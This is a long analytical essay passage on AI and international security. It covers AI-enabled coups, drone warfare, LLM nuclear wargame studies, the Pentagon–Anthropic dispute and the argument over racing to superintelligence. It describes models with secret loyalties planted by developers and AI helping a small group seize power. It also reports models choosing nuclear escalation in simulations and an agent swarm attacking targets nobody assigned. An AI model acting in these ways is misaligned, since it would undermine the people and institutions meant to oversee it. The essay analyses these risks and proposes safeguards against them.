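AI could also spare personal rulers the need for coup-proofing, which weakens their armies. A ruler whose weapons did not depend on soldiers who might mutiny could build a strong military without fearing a coup by its generals. But whoever built, updated or hacked the software might then be able to overthrow the ruler.

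### Coups with AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power even in an established democracy. A head of government, a military commander or the executives of an AI company might lead the group. In the past, such leaders needed many people to cooperate with them, but AI could do much of the work those people did.

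Davidson and colleagues identify three sources of danger. The first is AI that openly obeys one leader, for example if a president insists that military systems follow his orders, even illegal ones. The second is AI with a secret loyalty that a developer builds in and users cannot easily detect. The third is a few people having sole access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

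Their proposed safeguards address each of these risks. Developers and governments would agree on rules that stop AI from helping anyone seize power, and would build those rules into the systems. Independent experts would check models for secret loyalties, and tighter security would make such loyalties harder to insert. Several bodies, including the legislature and outside overseers, would have access to the most capable systems. Governments would also buy military AI from more than one supplier and divide control over it.

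The argument depends on AI that can replace large numbers of skilled people without constant supervision, so it is more useful for deciding what governments should prepare for than for judging what a president could do this year. Military commanders also have reason to dislike the safeguards, because a system that can refuse an illegal order might refuse a legal one by mistake during a war.

A coup of this kind would also affect relations between great powers. If an elected leader used AI to escape every domestic check, the country would become a personalist regime, the type with the worst record of starting disputes. Foreign governments might not notice the change for some time, since elections and parliamentary debates could continue.

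### Wars with few casualties

Some evidence supports Kant's idea that voters restrain leaders because they bear the burdens of war. In *Drafting Support for War* (2011), Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky found that Americans were less willing to support a war if it would involve conscription. An army of machines would remove that reason for opposition.

Experiments on drones and autonomous weapons suggest the same. In a series of experiments for *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found Americans more willing to support an attack by drones than one by ground troops, though the size of the difference depended on the attack's purpose. Earlier polls had found most Americans opposed to autonomous weapons, but in Horowitz's experiments for *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), people became much more willing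 to use them if this would protect American forces, and more willing to develop them if other countries were doing so. Public opposition may therefore be weakest in an arms race.

Fewer casualties can also make a clash easier to contain. In Erik Lin-Greenberg's wargames for *Wargame of Drones* (2022), players retaliated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Donald Trump prepared a strike in response but called it off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

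Drones could make clashes more common but less likely to escalate, so their effect on the risk of war depends on which change is larger. Suppose two rivals have 10 clashes a year between crewed aircraft, each with a 4 percent chance of escalating. They can expect 0.4 escalations a year. If drones double the number of clashes but cut the chance to 1 percent, the expected number falls to 0.2. If drones make clashes five times as common, with the same 1 percent chance, it rises to 0.5. The surveys show that voters would allow more clashes, but they don't measure how many more.

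Most of this evidence concerns limited attacks in which the United States had little to fear at home. A war with China could kill many American civilians even if no American soldiers fought, so voters would still have a strong reason to oppose it. They would have less reason to object to a cyberattack or a small drone strike that might lead to such a war.

### Watching leaders with AI

AI could also strengthen the people who are supposed to check a leader. A congressional committee with a few dozen staff members cannot read every contract the Pentagon signs, but it could use AI to look for the unusual ones. Judges could use it to search large document collections for evidence that officials withheld something. Reporters already follow troop movements with satellite images, and software can compare thousands of these images. AI systems can also keep a record of every order they receive, which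 human subordinates rarely do.

All of this requires access to records, but Congress cannot search those that the president has classified and will not share, and a leader who controls the logs can delete them. Congress and the courts may also get their AI tools through the executive. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, an agency that answers to the president, announced a deal with Anthropic to supply its model Claude to all three branches of government. In China the same technology would mostly help Xi Jinping monitor everyone else, since the country has no independent legislature or court that could use it to oversee him.

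According to an AI Frontiers article, another reason to expect less change is that leaders do not like to give up decisions. A politician who would not let a machine choose a Supreme Court justice is unlikely to let one decide on nuclear war. The article predicts that autocrats will be even more reluctant. Under China's "chairman responsibility system", only Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order the use of nuclear weapons. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decision-making.

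This is good evidence that Xi will not hand his own decisions to a machine, but not that he would keep humans in the roles below him. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese leaders want machines that follow human orders and let Beijing steer military operations directly. A ruler who distrusted his generals would want the same. The understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen, that humans must take part in military decisions, would not prevent Xi from replacing his subordinates with machines, because one human at the top would be enough to satisfy it.

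### AI advice in a nuclear crisis

A leader who delegates no decisions to AI may still ask it for advice. This could help rulers whose advisers are afraid of them, since a model has no career or family to protect. But developers train chatbots partly on what users like, which can reward flattery. A ruler who controls the developer can also demand a more flattering model.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, behave when they play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played one game against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To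 represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more dangerous one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

The models used nuclear weapons often:

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened strategic strikes | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
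| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident made an already extreme choice worse. Both sides engaged in nuclear signaling, such as putting forces on alert, in 95 percent of games. News reports often misstate this figure as the share of the time that the models used nuclear weapons, and AI Frontiers repeats a version of this claim.

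Eight of the 30 options involved making a concession, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of choices.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior most. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every match against the other models. In games with one, it used them every time and won 75 percent of its matches. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effects of the two. The result is still worrying for a race over AI, because a leader who believes a rival will have a decisive advantage by a certain date also faces a deadline.

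These were games played only by AI models. Real leaders have usually been far more careful with nuclear weapons, but they also had more at stake. Some of the aggression may come from the setup, in which one side had a risk-tolerant leader and every game ended with a winner. The models were also acting as leaders rather than advising them. A president could ignore a recommendation to use nuclear weapons, though perhaps less easily with ten minutes to decide and no other plan.

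### Two answers for a defense minister

Different AI models can give opposite advice on the same question. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 scenarios based on simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In one, the defense minister of a mid-sized country must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on lethal autonomous weapons or deploy them quickly, while a rival makes the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended rapid deployment, while Claude Opus 4.5 recommended accepting the limits.

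Opus's answer is better for the two countries together. But the scenario is a prisoner's dilemma, so accelerating is better for the minister's own country, and Grok gave the advice many defense ministers would expect. The apparent difference in quality is partly a difference over whose interests an adviser should serve.

The models disagree in more than one scenario. Cobben and colleagues tested 15 models, each playing both sides. In the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, Opus 4.5 reached the jointly best outcome 98 percent of the time, GPT-5.2 59 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 9 percent, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 8 percent and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 percent. Nationality does not explain these differences, since the least cooperative model is American. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories describing the games, most models acted more selfishly, and when they removed the stories, the models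 nearly always defected. A general who asked for advice using a payoff table could therefore get a more aggressive answer than a diplomat who described the same situation in words.

Cobben and colleagues also tried ways to improve the results. The most effective was a trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side, which raised the share of jointly best outcomes from 62 to about 93 percent in the six models they tested. The United States and China have no mediator whom both trust that much. Letting the models exchange messages sometimes made the results worse. In games of chicken, where the worst outcome is a crash because neither side swerves, it raised the share of crashes from 6 to 26 percent, because models that expected the other side to swerve often went straight.

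Neither study tested the models that governments could buy in December 2026. GT-HarmBench uses two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5, but only to grade the reasoning of the models it tested. Newer models might be more cautious or more aggressive than the tested ones, and these results cannot show which.

### Would shared advisers make leaders more alike?

If presidents and party leaders all consulted similar AI systems, it might matter less who they were. An experiment with older models gives this idea some support. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked models to score 640 versions of a decision to invade another country on a scale from 0 to 100, and ran each version 100 times. For the main model, GPT-4o mini, high domestic support raised the score by about 26 points and a high chance of victory raised it by about 23. Deaths, economic damage and foreign condemnation each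 lowered it by much less. Domestic support and the chance of victory also had the largest effects on the scores of most other models.

But the models differed greatly in how willing they were to invade, with average scores of 2.1 for GPT-4o and 39.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Those two more capable models also gave more weight to a closing window of opportunity, which is the reasoning behind preventive war. A leader who wanted support for an invasion could ask a different model, just as leaders can appoint advisers who agree with them.

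Xi and an American president would also be unlikely to trust the same AI adviser. Each would worry that the other side had tampered with it or had tested it to predict its recommendations. If they did share one, it could raise or lower the risk of war. Suppose an adviser mistakes a false alarm for an attack 10 percent of the time. If one mistake is enough to start a war, two independent advisers would cause a war 19 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a shared adviser that makes the same mistake for both sides. If war requires both sides to be wrong, the risk falls to 1 percent with independent advisers but stays at 10 percent with a shared one.

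Shared advice would therefore narrow the differences between leaders only if they used the same model, described the situation similarly and followed the answer. Leaders with firm views are the least likely to do that.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

If leaders come to depend less on soldiers and officials, they will depend more on the companies that supply their AI. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the first serious test of whether such a company can restrain a government.

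The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the use of Claude began. US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the Pentagon told the company to allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous killing and argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

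Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon would never give its other suppliers a veto. He threatened that if Anthropic did not agree within three days, he would either label it a risk to the military supply chain or compel it under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology.

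Anthropic had less power than the word "veto" implies. Its restrictions on military use were contract terms that it could not enforce by technical means. It could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, and the Pentagon could buy from its competitors. In practice, it could refuse to sign and say why in public, much as Richardson could resign but not stop someone else from carrying out Nixon's order. A company's refusal restrains a government much more if its competitors refuse too. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in a personal capacity.

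The government answers that even this much influence is a security risk. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael said after a later ruling that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command". His concern is reasonable, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and Davidson and colleagues count company executives among the people who might misuse AI to seize power. A supplier that could disable weapons because it disliked a war would be dangerous. But Anthropic had asked for two limits in advance and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so it is hard to describe its actions as an attempt to take command.

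### What the courts have decided

The government used two laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged them in two courts. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. By then the government had dropped its argument that the company could tamper with Claude after the Pentagon installed it, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. Lin found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticizing them, and had denied it a fair process. The law at issue in her court also applies only to sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she found that Anthropic did not fit that description.

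On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The law behind it covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training a model to refuse certain tasks as manipulation. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defense system might "fail to engage".

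Lin and the appeals court were applying differently worded laws, but they also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin thought it was reacting to what Anthropic said in public, and the appeals court thought the reason was Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. The appeals court noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating through years of the company's advocacy. Lin relied on what officials said at the time and on their continued interest in working with Anthropic, which she found inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

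Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the appeals ruling because the law's references to sabotage and malice suggested to her that "manipulate" also meant something hostile or deceptive. She warned that the government could now treat any contractor as a security threat for enforcing lawful restrictions in good faith. National Law Review notes that the court's reading could cover a supplier that merely sends out software updates.

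Both rulings stand for now. The California court has permanently blocked one designation, but the other remains in force, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work, though the appeals ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude. According to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on November 18 to refuse. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

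The dispute shows American checks partly working. Lin first ruled for Anthropic on March 26, within a month of Trump's order, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. No court in China would rule against Xi like that. But about two weeks later the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. A smaller company might have given in, but Anthropic's reported valuation had still risen above $900 billion, as the appeals court pointed out.

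Congress could settle the underlying question by passing laws that limit autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. These limits would bind every supplier and every president, and voters could remove the legislators who set them. In its defense authorization act for 2025, Congress already called for keeping a human involved in nuclear decisions. Until it legislates on the other two uses, "all lawful uses" will include anything that older laws don't forbid.

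## The argument that democracies should win the race

Dario Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous killing or mass surveillance of Americans, but he also wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. Many people hold both views. They fear what any government might do with very powerful AI, and most of all what an autocracy might do with it.

### The case for a democratic lead

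Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in June 2024, in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. He argues that a country with superintelligence could defeat one without it, even one with nuclear weapons. A dictator who had it might also be impossible to remove, because robot soldiers would not mutiny and software could check every citizen for signs of disloyalty.

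He defends democracy because free societies can notice and correct their mistakes. A dictator with superintelligence could make one party's mistakes permanent. His argument does not depend on Americans having better values, and he says he does not know what the right values are.

Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead would make AI safer. American developers would have to rush if they were only two months ahead, but with a two-year lead they could stop for several months, or devote their computers to safety research, and still finish first. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs.

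Amodei made a similar case in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman). He also hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the dominance the United States had after the Cold War.

Amodei has since changed his mind about speed but not about who should lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. In 2023 he saw little sense in a pause, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But in November 2026 he still called a pause infeasible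 and undesirable, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

Aschenbrenner later started an investment fund that bets on rapid AI progress, so he probably still stands by his forecast. It is less clear whether he still considers a safety treaty with China fanciful, as he did in 2024.

The argument has four premises:

1. Some country will soon gain a decisive advantage from AI.
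2. A democracy would use that advantage with more restraint than an autocracy.
3. Racing makes it more likely that a democracy gets it.
4. The gain is larger than the added risk of war and loss of control.

If all four are true, democracies should race.

### Would anyone gain a decisive advantage?

Aschenbrenner compares the military advantage from a lead in AI to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology, and it destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks while losing 31. If AI compresses a century of military progress into ten years, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's.

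The actual American lead over China is about six months, which at that rate equals only five years of ordinary progress. For a six-month lead to equal 25 years of ordinary progress, military technology would have to advance by 50 such years every year. Factories would also have to build the new weapons. China also has nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, give further reasons to doubt that a small lead would be enough. If AI improves in steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. A large lead is also hard to keep. AI companies are usually thought to be at the second or third level on a five-level scale of computer security, where the top level can stop the best-equipped foreign spies. A rival that steals a model has caught up, at least for a while. Aschenbrenner agrees that American companies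 are easy to steal from, and wants them to lock down their research.

He answers the point about small leads by arguing that a few months could be decisive if AI starts to improve itself very quickly. But developers are also most likely to lose control during such rapid improvement, and then no country would have the advantage. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why factories, energy, alliances and engineers should stop mattering once one country has a better model. Nobody can settle this by studying today's systems. The premise does not need to be certain, though, since even a 10 percent chance that a rival could soon dominate everyone else would be a serious threat.

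### Would a democracy show more restraint?

An American official can favor racing without believing that democracies are more restrained, because any state would rather have advanced AI than face a rival that has it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore separate the claim that racing serves a country's interests from the claim that it is morally right. Only the moral claim gives someone in Brazil or Indonesia a reason to hope that the United States wins.

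Katzke and Futerman object that an AI system strong enough to dominate other countries would also let the people who control it dominate their own. A race makes this worse, because the winner has to work quickly and in secret, without consulting the public. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner fears permanent dictatorship abroad, but that an American monopoly could also produce a dictator in the United States.

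Amodei accepts part of this. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that AI-enabled authoritarianism terrified him, but he named AI companies as the next danger after authoritarian governments, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he also wanted democracies to rule out using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own citizens, and that he worried autonomous weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button". The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), complains that Amodei's later proposals do not address how to control the officials who would hold a kill switch over AI.

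The best reply is that a would-be dictator in the United States would have to overcome elections, courts and a free press, whereas Xi Jinping would face none of these. That seems right, but it makes the premise depend on how well American institutions are working when the technology arrives, and experts think they have weakened since 2024.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The only historical test of how a democracy behaves with a weapon that nobody else has ran from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. It did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly, although some prominent people thought it should at least threaten to. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to build the bomb. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested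 using the threat of war to make the Soviet Union accept international control.

The small size of the arsenal explains much of the restraint. The United States had 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. It stored them in pieces, and 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would not force a surrender. The Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in the meantime.

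Harry Truman's own views also mattered. In 1948 he refused to hand the bombs over to the military because he thought of them as weapons that killed women and children. But he had approved the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki when Japan could not reply in kind, and 85 percent of Americans told Gallup they agreed with the bombing.

Democracy probably helped in a less direct way. Soldiers and their families demanded a quick return home, and the armed forces shrank from 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, far too few to occupy the Soviet Union. Truman also believed that a democracy should not start a preventive war, which he called in 1950 "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries like the United States".

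The years after the monopoly help separate these explanations. By 1953 the United States had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons, roughly ten times as many as the Soviet Union, and a new president from the other party, Dwight Eisenhower. He considered preventive war, but his government ruled it out in 1954. A small arsenal and Truman's character therefore cannot be the whole explanation. But the Soviet Union could by then have destroyed cities in Western Europe, so both presidents still had reason to fear the consequences. An AI system that gave the United States a decisive advantage would remove that fear, and no democracy has ever been in that position.

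The monopoly also did not lead to international control. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international agency run all dangerous atomic work, and that no country be able to veto the punishment of those that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was in place. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and it kept working on its own with help from spies at Los Alamos. It abstained when a United Nations commission voted on the plan that December, and the plan was never adopted.

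Aschenbrenner draws the opposite lesson from nuclear history. He says American power made it possible to stop the spread of nuclear weapons by offering other countries peaceful nuclear technology in return for not building bombs, and he calls this the only approach that has worked. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968, when five countries already had the bomb. The United States negotiated it with the Soviet Union when each could destroy the other, and had not secured such an agreement in the four years when it alone had the bomb.

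### Would racing help a democracy win?

Aschenbrenner worries that China could outbuild the United States if its leaders began to take superintelligence seriously. In about a decade, China added as much electricity capacity as the entire United States has, and electricity may limit the largest AI projects more than chips do. He wrote this in 2024, but his point about construction still holds.

Building data centers and securing them against theft could lengthen an American lead more than dropping safety precautions would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from an American advantage of about ten to one in computing power and estimates that the main safety proposals would change the race by only 1 or 2 percent. If China can steal American models, faster American progress also gives it better models to steal.

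Racing may also prompt a competitor to race. China does not yet seem to be racing to superintelligence, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that an American race could give it a reason to start. Similarly, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead by safe example also encourages its competitors to race to superintelligence.

The objection is weaker if China would have raced anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no country is certain its rival will race whatever happens, and that a country can influence its rival through threats and agreements. They do not say what a country should do if it were certain.

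### Is the gain worth the risk?

Katzke and Futerman argue that a country can race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals do not understand the stakes, it can hide the project, or its rivals think they can still win. Americans who favor racing have publicly announced the stakes, and the project would be too big to hide. And if China has a real chance of winning, racing does not guarantee a democratic victory.

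Rendall and colleagues say Aschenbrenner seems to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without China attacking first, and could then frighten Beijing into accepting American rules or overthrow the Communist Party without unacceptable harm. Aschenbrenner expects strong incentives for a first strike, and the deal he proposes offering China is meant partly to prevent one. But the United States would make the offer once it was sure to win, which is when China would have the most reason to attack and the least ability to hold an American president to a promise. In an interview quoted in Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Aschenbrenner said the contest will decide whether the Chinese Communist Party survives, and the party's leaders are unlikely to be reassured by an offer from people who think this way.

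The danger of war and the value of winning both depend on how much power superintelligence would give the country that gets it first. If nuclear weapons would still deter that country, as James Fearon believes, China has little reason to attack, but the United States also gains much less by being first. Someone who thinks the winner would gain an enormous advantage should expect China to take great risks to stop it.

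A race would also leave less time for safety. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Much of their work is testing for dangerous behavior, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a failed test is of little use if the race keeps the developer from stopping. Making AI obey its owners would not avert a preventive war or stop the owners from misusing it.

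An invented example shows how the premises depend on each other. Suppose a contest over AI can end only in victory for an autocracy, victory for a democracy or a catastrophe. Racing lowers the chance that an autocracy wins by 10 percentage points and raises the chance of a catastrophe by 5, so a democracy's chance of winning rises by the other 5. If a democratic winner always keeps its checks on power and an autocratic winner never develops any, racing is worthwhile if unchecked rule over the world would be more than half as bad as the catastrophe. Now suppose a democratic winner loses its checks 30 percent of the time, and an autocratic winner develops some 10 percent of the time. Racing then lowers the chance of unchecked autocratic rule by 9 points but raises the chance of unchecked rule by a former democracy by 1.5, a net cut of 7.5 points. Unchecked rule would now have to be more than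 two-thirds as bad as the catastrophe to justify racing. If careful developers kept the added risk of catastrophe down to 2 points, a democracy's chance of winning would rise by 8 points, the net cut would be 6.6 points, and unchecked rule would have to be only about 30 percent as bad.

With any of these numbers, people who consider a permanent world dictatorship nearly as bad as human extinction should favor racing. Those who think a dictatorship would probably end one day should put more weight on avoiding catastrophe.

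### If the two countries swapped governments

Imagine that China became a liberal democracy overnight and the United States a one-party state, while both kept their chips, models and weapons.

| Fear | Where it is strongest today | Where it would be strongest after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The leading country will gain the power to disarm us | Beijing | Beijing |
| The rival will catch up and overtake us | Washington | Washington |
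| The winner will impose a permanent dictatorship | Among people who fear a Chinese victory | Among people who fear an American victory |
| AI will escape human control | Both | Both |

If the United States and China swapped political systems, most of the fears would remain, because they come from who is ahead or from the technology itself. Chinese leaders would still worry about their nuclear deterrent, probably more than before, since the American government that might disarm them would now answer to nobody. A democratic Beijing would probably still claim Taiwan. One country would still be a democracy and the other an autocracy, so the democratic peace would give no more reason for confidence than it does now.

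If China were the democracy and the United States the dictatorship, the only change would be that the fear of dictatorship applied to the United States. Anyone who believes that democracies should win would then have to hope that China caught up, and would have to oppose American controls on chip exports. An American official who could not accept that is arguing for the United States rather than for democracy. Officials are supposed to argue for their own country, but this gives other countries no reason to agree.

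Swapping the American and Chinese systems of government is artificial, because a country's system of government affects what it can build. American laboratories employ many researchers born in China, some of whom might not have moved to a one-party state. It is easier to imagine a change in only one country. If American democracy failed and China stayed as it is, neither leading country would be a democracy, and the argument would give no reason to favor either.

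### Leading, sharing and halting

People who reject an all-out race have three main alternatives.

| | Use a lead to buy time | Build it together | Halt together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would be ahead | The United States | Neither country | Whoever was ahead at the start |
| What it needs | A long lead and a leader willing to spend it | Shared control of research and its results | Inspections that can find a hidden project |
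| Main danger | The leader keeps racing, or the rival attacks | Whoever runs the project has no competitor | One side secretly restarts |

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both plan to use an American lead to make time for safety work. Aschenbrenner gives the example of a six-month delay in the middle of an intelligence explosion, which would use up the entire current lead. Both plans also depend on a president who wants to use the lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Trump does, and he has since said that the United States will not be putting on the brakes.

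A joint project would remove the fear of losing the race. Rendall and colleagues trace the idea to Baruch's plan and its predecessor, and expect it to face similar obstacles. The United States and China would have to share their best research with a military rival, and if the project broke up, each would keep what it had learned. Whoever ran it would also hold the kind of power that people fear in a national monopoly. Joint work on safety alone is easier to arrange, since neither country gains if the other loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, for example, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

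A mutual halt would avoid the most danger if it held. AI Impacts asks why a halt should be so hard when Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all say that AI threatens humanity and could presumably call Xi. But when three of the four called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump rejected it within two days, so China was not the only obstacle.

Aschenbrenner raises a more serious objection to a halt: cheating could be far more tempting than it was under Cold War arms treaties. Those treaties were stable because each side kept thousands of weapons, so secretly building a few more gained nothing, whereas a few months of secret work on AI might bring a decisive advantage. A halt would also probably last only years or decades, because algorithms keep improving. Amodei prefers a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He compares it to the treaties that limited nuclear missiles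 in the 1970s and calls it barely possible, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

### Who leads and how fast

The slogan that democracies must win the race combines a view about who should lead with a view about how fast to develop AI. Amodei and Trump agree that the United States should lead but disagree about the pace. The newsletter post *America First* discusses whether the United States is far enough ahead to slow down without other countries doing the same.

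How long the United States could slow down and still keep its lead depends on how much it slows. Suppose it leads by six months and China's pace does not change. If American developers work at 98 percent of their present speed, the lead lasts 25 years. At 90 percent it lasts five years, and at 50 percent only one. It would last longer if China's progress depends partly on copying American models, because China would slow down too. The United States could therefore take modest precautions without any agreement, but it would need one to slow down drastically.

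A joint slowdown, however, would prolong the American lead. If both countries halved their speed, China would need a year instead of six months to reach the point where the United States is today. Beijing has noticed that slowdown proposals tend to keep China behind. In his September essay, Amodei also called for tighter chip controls, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) thinks China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal.

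Governments can at least treat who leads and how fast AI develops as separate choices. Chip controls and better security against theft mainly affect who leads. Waiting periods before a new model is allowed to help build its successor mainly affect speed. Scrapping safety rules in the name of beating China makes AI development somewhat faster and, if the estimate of 1 or 2 percent is roughly right, adds very little to the American lead.
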